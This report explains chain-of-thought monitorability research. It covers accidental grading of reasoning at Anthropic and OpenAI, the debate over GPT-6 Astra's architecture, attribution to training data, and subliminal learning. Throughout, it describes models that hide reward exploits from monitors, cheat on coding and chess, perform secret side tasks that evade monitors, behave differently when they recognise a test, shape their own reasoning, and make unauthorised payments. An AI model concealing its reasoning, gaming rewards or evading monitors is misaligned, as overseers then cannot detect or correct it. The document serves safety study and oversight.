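Training a model to reason more briefly, which saves money, can also make the reasoning it shows less complete or readable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for reaching correct answers with less reasoning. An AI judge rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the average fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48, after a short run of 200 training steps.

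Even careful monitoring can create some pressure against models revealing exploits in their chain of thought. If a developer uses a chain-of-thought monitor to find loopholes in training tasks and closes only those, the remaining loopholes will be the ones that models exploit without writing about them. Baker and colleagues used their monitor this way and found no evidence of harm, but they thought the risk deserved study.

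### How to measure monitorability

A developer needs a measurement to tell whether training has damaged a model's chain of thought. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments.

In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether this affects its behaviour. A monitor then has to find evidence of the effect in the model's reasoning. A process test uses a problem with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list those solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts a property of the output that researchers can verify independently. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the example of cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to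 complete honestly.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets out a basic score, which is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 attempts that involve misbehavior and doesn't flag 90 of 100 innocent ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may choose the hinted answer without any influence from the hint. If it gives that answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without, the hint accounts for only (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75% of the cases. The monitor therefore needs to flag only 75% of them for full marks. The formula is:

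score = min(1, F / R) × √(N₁ × N₀)

F is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, and R is the share that the hint accounts for. N₁ is the share of other answers that the monitor correctly does not flag when the hint is present, and N₀ is the share of all answers that it does not flag when there is no hint. With F at 0.6, R at 0.75 and both N values at 0.9, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Yan and Hewitt applied the same formula with the faulty reward in place of the hint and got an average score of 0.13, which is lower than a coin toss would get.

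OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable on this suite, and more so when they reasoned for longer. But scores were very low on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. A smaller model that reasoned longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it cost more to run, which is one form of the monitorability tax.

OpenAI also tracked the score during two frontier reinforcement learning runs, where it rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. This may be consistent with Yan and Hewitt's result if the rewards in those runs mostly agreed with the tasks. Two runs by one company can't establish a general rule, and OpenAI says much larger runs might still do damage.

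Each evaluation in the suite covers only one aspect of reasoning, models may recognise that they are being tested, and well-behaved models provide few examples of misbehaviour to detect. Engels and colleagues ran into this last problem when they had nothing to score because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one outcome-property dataset available to them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a different measure, whether a human could follow the reasoning, as an early warning that monitorability is declining.

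### Accidental grading at Anthropic

Both major cases of accidental grading came to light in 2026, at companies that had meant to keep graders away from the models' reasoning. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it went unnoticed through the training of several models.

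Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. Graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

Anthropic later revised the numbers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes new estimates from the company's August 2026 report, which cover more models. The estimated share is at least 5.1% for Mythos Preview and at least 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic added that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

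Redwood suggests that someone reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the 8% leak. The right-hand column below gives the chance that such a sample includes at least one leak, assuming the examples come evenly from all episodes.

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning | Chance that 100 random samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
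| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

A quick reading would almost certainly have exposed the problem in Mythos Preview but would probably have missed it in Opus 4.6. It would have had at most about a 1% chance of exposing the earlier leak of under 0.01%.

The leaks' effect on the models is less clear, and in April Anthropic was uncertain about it. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it wasn't using the wording as a private code there. But on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview's success rate in cases with long reasoning was about 3.8%, up from roughly zero for earlier models. According to thezvi, Anthropic's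 August report attributes substantial damage to the leak on the basis of this test, though it found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. The test score alone can't establish the cause, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors.

Redwood treats the accidents mainly as evidence of poor process. It estimates that noticing the error would have taken a few person-hours, and a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks. Redwood also believes that Claude models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, but it doubts that the accidents are the main reason. It thinks a likelier cause is that Claude doesn't separate its thinking sharply from its answers, so training pressure on the answers also affects the thinking.

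### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and for GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The company found this with a new automated system that searched past runs. GPT-5.5 was unaffected.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, based mainly on two results. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the score from Guan and colleagues' suite stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected.

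Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its author says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused about deploying these models. The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect on the graders, which had been a real possibility.

The evidence can't rule out a small effect repeated many times. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases because their prompts differ, so OpenAI's comparison could miss an effect if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of verdicts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Redwood guesses that the whole run used about ten trillion tokens, so 1% of the tokens in those attempts would be about 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks this could be more than researchers used in almost any published experiment on how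 quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

The suite could also miss the most important change. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score each time. The model might learn to leave out such remarks without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the suite's score would stay the same. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed such remarks. A monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, but developers would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with its goals.

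OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood finds the experiments convincing for the properties they measured but suspects rare admissions may change at a different speed. It also accepted some of OpenAI's statements without seeing the supporting evidence, and says the case wouldn't convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

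### Training that makes inspection easier

Training can also improve what a model shows. Yan and Hewitt worked out what the reward actually favoured and taught the model to write it down. They saved attempts and their scores throughout the first training run, then asked another AI model to describe the pattern. Next they trained the base model again, including the description in half of the prompts for generating attempts. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms about models with a correct reward, especially on the task of comparing two answers. Because the method needs records from the first run and then a second run, it is closer to repeating the training stage than to repairing a finished model.

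Anwar and colleagues tried a fix that doesn't require knowing what went wrong. They reward a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows it. The model writes several chains of thought for each prompt, and the algorithm divides the answer's probability after its own chain by its average probability across all the chains. The reward is the logarithm of that ratio, divided by the answer's length in tokens. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.3 on average, the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, the reward is 0. A second term penalises changes in which answers follow a given chain, to discourage the model from giving words new private meanings.

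On the model with shortened reasoning, this repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 24% on competition mathematics. The researchers also tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on coding tasks and hide it from a monitor. Before the repair, the model cheated 86% of the time and the monitor caught 1.4% of those cases. Afterwards, it cheated 27% of the time and the monitor caught 37%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%.

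This is a counterexample to the idea that bad rewards permanently spoil a chain of thought. But the repair was partial, and much of the gain came from the model cheating less, so the result doesn't show that the model disclosed everything it had hidden. A repair also can't recover remarks a model would have made during the original training run, which may be the evidence an investigator wants.

### Networks trained for faster verification

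The idea of training a network to be easier to inspect is older than reasoning models. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) applied it to the formal verification of image classifiers in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. A verifier tries to prove that no small change to an image will make the network misclassify it.

The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If a small change to the image could push a unit's input to either side of zero, the verifier may have to consider both cases, and twenty such units can produce about a million combinations.

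Xiao and colleagues first trained networks to have more weights at or near zero, then removed the smallest weights. Before this change, the verifier could prove only 19% of images safe for a small network that read handwritten digits, with an hour per image. Afterward, it could prove 89% safe with two minutes per image. The network's ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

They then added a training penalty for units that could go either way:

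penalty = −tanh(1 + u × l)

Here u and l are the highest and lowest inputs the unit could receive. With u = 2 and l = 1, the unit is always on and the penalty is about −1, its lowest value. With u = 2 and l = −1, the penalty rises to 0.76. The digit networks became another 4 to 13 times faster to verify, and their accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of the comparison networks. On the hardest task, which involved small colour photographs, the share of images that the verifier could prove safe rose from 7% to 20%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 51% to 40%.

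Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues introduced a method that calculates ranges for the units during training and combines them with exact verification. Other researchers had trained networks to suit faster, approximate proofs, but these proofs worked much less well on networks trained for a different proof method. A model trained to suit one inspection tool may therefore be harder to inspect with another.

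Xiao and colleagues' work is good evidence that planning for inspection can make an otherwise infeasible check feasible. But their networks had only a few layers, and the researchers could write the property they wanted to prove as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for whether a language model's reasoning is candid.

### What to settle before reinforcement learning starts

A developer first has to decide and write down what each grader may see, because the Opus 4 incident apparently began with a misunderstanding about the policy. The decision has to cover filters on training examples as well as reward code. Anthropic, for instance, let filters read the reasoning in some transcripts of earlier models before fine-tuning on those transcripts. It keeps its main monitors and audits out of training entirely. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate test to use while fixing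 it, and take the corrective training data from a third source.

The written rule then needs an automatic check, because training environments come from many teams and any of them can make the mistake. Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in random attempts and seeing whether the reward changes by more than its normal variation. According to Webull, a trading platform with a news feed, Anthropic's new controls aim to bring leaks below 0.1% of episodes. At that rate, a check would need about 3,000 random samples for a 95% chance of including at least one leak, which is a lot for a person to read but easy for a program.

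A developer also needs a saved checkpoint so that it can return to an earlier point in training. The same checkpoint can provide the baseline for measuring monitorability. When Anthropic found an unrelated fault in the training data for Fable 5, it restarted training from a point before the faulty data. Tests of monitorability should include rare admissions as well as average scores, because OpenAI's evidence couldn't cover rare admissions.

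All of this can wait until pretraining is over, but even a baseline taken at that point may reflect how earlier models were trained. Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones in the same way. This chain goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

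## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's architecture

Architecture and rewards both affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read, and their effects are hard to separate once the model exists. In September 2026 this problem led to a public argument about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders heard about a change to its architecture only days before its release, and had to judge the change from a news report, a short post by OpenAI's chief scientist and the company's own test results.

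### The report and the reply

At the start of that month The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which would make it a looped transformer. The article also mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

Before OpenAI had responded to the report, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the few red lines in the industry. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who called the design "potentially reckless". Wildeford's reason was that after several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, in July, reading the models' chains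 of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on Wednesday 2 September that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes to the architecture. The two sides had started from the same position (TNW, 2026). Pachocki and researchers at Redwood had both put their names to the July 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues that called monitorability a fragile opportunity.

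The reply did not settle whether Astra uses loops. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, thinks it probably does, but notes that a factor of two could also mean twice as many ordinary layers. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputed The Information's account. The company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said this wasn't intentional.

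### The case for OpenAI

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that doubling GPT-4's depth is a small step compared with continuous latent reasoning. It adds that a looped model may even be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth, because reusing the same weights restricts what it can compute. The paper guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, and cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena.

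Published looped models suggest that developers may not want many loops anyway. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

Raschka adds that better models tend to need less written reasoning whatever their architecture. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but few people would conclude from this that Sol is much harder to interpret. On this view, Astra writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

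### The case for the critics

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at Redwood, welcomed Pachocki's figure but noted that it described only how OpenAI was running the model at the time. Astra might have a "dial" for the number of loops, set low for now. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could run the model at much greater depth with little or no extra training, whether it was unusually capable without written reasoning, and whether the design made it natural to scale up depth in later models.

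Some looped designs, such as Huginn, let the operator choose how many loops the model runs. Huginn's score on a common-sense test levels off after about eight loops, but its mathematics and coding scores improve with more. An operator who cares about those abilities therefore has a reason to run more loops. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra would respond in the same way.

Looping also changes developers' incentives. Adding ordinary layers makes all of pretraining slower and more expensive, and the developer can't add more when the model is running. With a looped model, the developer can do most of the training at a low loop count and try a higher one afterwards. If many loops turn out to be practical, somebody is more likely to build a very deep looped model than a very deep ordinary one.

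Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Savings in computing power might tempt those companies, but the size of the savings is uncertain. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison, with compute per token, number of weights and memory requirements held roughly equal, in which the estimated saving in training compute was 6.8% to 18%.

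The critics' case is strongest on future models. A statement about current depth can't rule out a later increase, and Pachocki made no promise in the post about future depth.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day of the release. It reports results on the monitorability suite by Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. OpenAI varied what the monitor could read:

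| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a smaller gap at longer ones |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the fall in the first row came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which were more often empty or nearly empty and more likely to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests, including SHADE-Arena and a set of impossible coding tasks. But users choose an effort setting rather than a length, and at medium effort Astra writes much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

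The gap remained even at longer lengths on two tests, one covering destructive actions and the other using health questions that included a patient's opinion. OpenAI's change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. Bürger and colleagues saw something similar when a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis without appearing in the reasoning.

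Astra's higher action-only score is only partly good news. On the health questions and one science test, its final answers revealed more about what had influenced them. On SHADE-Arena, it scored higher because it was worse at hiding a forbidden action, not because it was less inclined to hide it. Some of the other differences came from the monitor misjudging Sol.

OpenAI also tested controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. Each task combines an ordinary benchmark question with a rule for the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

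| Model | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example from the test, the rule was to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A high score is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so for other reasons. However, the test measures only the ability, not how often Astra would use it unprompted.

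The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests before release. Astra followed a rule about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute could generally understand Astra's compressed style but found more phrases with unclear meanings. It had limited time and didn't complete its tests of monitorability on tasks where the model acts over many steps. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that outside users rely on were missing.

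OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway because its alignment tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor that judged the chain of thought flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's, some of the improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Other tests don't have this weakness. In realistic office software, with no instructions about when to ask for approval, Astra caused unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

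### What caused the drop

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) blames a combination of trends and does not list architecture among them. Models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

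The system card is more specific about controllability. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause the rise in controllability. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. This supports OpenAI's view about the architecture, which normally stays the same throughout that stage and so can't explain the rise by itself. However, a deeper model might respond differently to the same training.

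OpenAI staff, including Pachocki, have also said that architecture changes haven't caused the wider fall in monitorability. However, the company found that controllability rises with the ability to work without a chain of thought, and extra depth could improve that ability.

Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Its estimate that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models doesn't contradict Pachocki's figure, because those models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower.

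A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. On the UK institute's mathematics test without written reasoning, Sol reached 3.6 minutes and Astra 30.9, about 8.6 times as long. If 1.3 times as many layers double this figure, as the experiments mentioned earlier suggest, an 8.6-fold increase would take about 2.3 times as many layers, which is within Redwood's range. But the 1.3 estimate comes from different tests on other models, loops probably help less than new layers, and Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training.

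OpenAI could separate these explanations by training two smaller models on the same data with the same rewards, one with loops and one without, and comparing their monitorability. The experiment would be most useful before the main training run, when the result could still affect the choice of architecture. Outsiders can't run it on Astra's design because they don't know the design.

### What rules set in advance would have settled

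Suppose OpenAI had already been subject to a limit on depth, a minimum monitorability score or a duty to disclose its architecture's depth. Each would have settled part of the argument:

| Question | Depth limit | Monitorability floor | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How deep is Astra? | Only whether it is within the limit | No | Yes |
| Is that depth acceptable? | Yes, by the agreed standard | No | No |
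| Could OpenAI raise the loop count later? | Yes, if the limit covers the highest usable setting | No, though a new test could detect the effect | Yes, if the report must cover that setting |
| Is the reasoning informative enough for release? | No | Yes, by the agreed standard | No, though outsiders could see the evidence |
| Did greater depth cause the drop? | No | No | Only if the report must compare architectures |
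| Will other companies go deeper? | Only if the limit binds them | Only if the floor binds them and extra depth lowers scores | No, though outsiders would find out sooner |

Of these rules, OpenAI would have needed only a depth limit before choosing Astra's architecture. The limit would also have needed a sensible baseline. By Pachocki's account, Astra would pass a limit of twice GPT-4's depth, but if Redwood's higher guess is right, it would fail a limit of twice its predecessor's depth.

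OpenAI could have set a monitorability floor much later, at any time before it saw the scores. The floor would have to specify what the monitor can read, at what effort setting and on which tests. Otherwise a company could cite Astra's higher action-only score while a critic cited its lower chain-of-thought score at medium effort. OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but the system card doesn't give the limit.

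A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what a disclosure rule might require. Companies would publish independently verified figures for the depth of every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements to the verifier, could be enough to verify the figures without access to the architecture. Companies would also let outside experts check their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and publish a policy on how they trade off monitorability against performance.

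Covering prototypes matters mainly because it allows debate to start earlier. Outsiders began arguing about Astra's architecture days before its release. If OpenAI had reported a prototype's depth months earlier, they could have had the same argument while the design was still relatively easy to change. Redwood Research accepts that this would require companies to reveal some intellectual property.

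## Training data and records that later audits need

Some of the questions about Astra concerned its history, such as whether a grader had ever read its reasoning and when its controllability began to rise. OpenAI could answer them only because it had evidence from the training run. The table lists similar questions and the record each one needs. An optimizer state is a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight and uses to decide how much to adjust it next.

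| Question | Record that answers it | Can anyone rebuild it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Was this text in the training data? | An index of every document and its source | Only in part, by testing the model for signs of the text |
| In what order did the model see the data? | The random seed and loading code, or a list of batches | Yes, if the seed, code and data all survive |
| Which rewards shaped the model? | The reward code, each grader's input and each attempt's score | The code perhaps, but not the scores |
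| When did a behaviour appear? | Checkpoints | Approximately, by repeating the training |
| How did one batch change the weights? | The checkpoint and optimizer state just before it | Approximately, by repeating the run up to that point |
| What did the model do while it was learning? | Sampled training transcripts | No, though an old checkpoint can produce new transcripts |

The order of training data matters because, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, data seen late in training influences a model more. They also cite evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of what it will end up memorising than smaller, fully trained models are.

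### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Training-data attribution means tracing an output or behaviour back to training examples. The ideal experiment would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. With a billion examples this would take a billion training runs, so researchers estimate the result instead. The best-known estimate is the influence function:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

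Here z is a training example and q is the output under investigation. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L has one number per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, averaged over the training data.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient is 2 for the training example and 3 for the output, and H is 4. The influence is then 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5. If there are 1,000 training examples, removing this one would raise the loss on the output by an estimated 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.0015. A positive score therefore means that the example helped.

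A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises problems with the theory as well. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Removing one example at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing one may change almost nothing.

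An auditor using the formula needs the final weights and the full text of the training data, because the formula uses a separate gradient for each example. Some other methods follow the course of training and require more records. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, includes TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, and a newer method that also accounts for the optimizer state.

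The right method depends on the question. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and retrained, and how each example affected one particular model. An audit of a deployed model usually concerns the second question, so it needs a record of the actual training run.

### How well attribution works

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small GPT-2-type models. For each grammatical pattern, they removed every sentence they could find that contained it, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences should rank as highly influential for those questions. With the best method for each pattern, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern ranged from 30% for reflexives such as "himself" to 86% for "there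 are" sentences.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one. A model may partly learn the answer "Paris" from how often the word occurs, so this isn't necessarily an error. But an auditor looking for the document that taught the model a fact will often not find it.

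In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. A method called TRAK found about 90% of these documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were fifty. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question brought the share close to zero. BM25, an old search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout, although the invented names made the right documents easier to match.

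Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two fixable causes. The usual loss multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a fact the model has learned with 99% confidence contributes only a hundredth of its signal. Averaging over a document then dilutes what remains. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found.

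Scoring whole documents also causes problems when someone uses the scores to decide what to remove. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's language ability. Coalson and colleagues then needed a new training run to penalise particular tokens during pretraining instead, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

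For attribution methods, the size of the training data is now a bigger obstacle than the size of the model. Liu and colleagues used four GPUs to run several of these methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters. Each run covered 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens in total. A trillion-token training set is almost four million times larger. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of 7- and 35-billion-parameter models in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

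### Similar text and identical text

Searching for training text that resembles the output takes less computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* for Steerling-8B, a model whose developers also added concept labels to its training data. They divided the data into about 11 billion chunks and represented the meaning of each as a list of 1,024 numbers. They compressed each list from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the finished index takes up 808 GB. When they searched for 1,000 chunks already in the index, the right chunk appeared in the top ten results 96.8% of the time.

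That figure shows that the compressed search works, but the chunks retrieved for an answer may have had no effect on that answer. Madsen and colleagues describe their method as a proxy for influence rather than a causal account.

Exact matching supports an even narrower conclusion. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. A match is strong evidence that the model had the chance to copy the passage, but not proof that it did, because a common phrase may have many sources. Exact matching also misses cases where a model can learn an idea from a document without reusing its wording. It needs the training text but no gradients or checkpoints, so it is the easiest of these methods to plan for.

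An auditor might start with text search, use influence functions on a shortlist, and then retrain a small model to test the most important findings. All three steps are possible only if someone has kept the training data. Only the last step tests cause and effect directly, and its results may not carry over to a larger model.

### Test material in the training data

The choice of training data can also weaken the tests that auditors run later. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) lists leaked data among the reasons that language models are hard to evaluate. A familiar problem is that a model may have memorised the answers. Published safety test scenarios, articles about them and transcripts of earlier models taking the tests also end up on the web, and a model trained on this material can learn to recognise a test. If it behaves better when it does, a good result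 is weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

Test designers often put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Searching for the string misses translations, quotations and discussions that leave it out. Developers can filter more thoroughly, but they have to do so before pretraining to keep the material out of the model altogether. Post-training might teach a model to ignore signs of a test, but it could also teach the model to stop mentioning them.

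If filtering fails to remove test material from the training data, an auditor can still search an index of the data before relying on a test, and write a new test if the text or anything close to it appears there. The developer could also measure the effect of the test material by training two small models, one with it and one without, and comparing how often each recognises a test. Small models may be worse at this than large ones, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the material has no effect on a large model.

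### Traits that nobody can find by reading the data

In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, trained a "student" model on the numbers, and found that the student came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

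A possible explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student can pick up other behaviour too. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, reports that Cloud and colleagues proved that such a step can't move the student away from the teacher.

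Students can also learn more worrying traits this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it couldn't win honestly. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both cases the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text itself.

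A small trial may not reveal that a student model is picking up traits from its teacher's data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained student models on filtered, unrelated data from a teacher model given an "evil" prompt. An AI judge rated 10.7% of the students' answers unsafe after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2% for a control.

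It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model. The effect disappeared when they updated all the student's weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but only 12.9% when there was no system prompt. Dubiński and Dong and their colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't answer this objection. However, Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image network without LoRA, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

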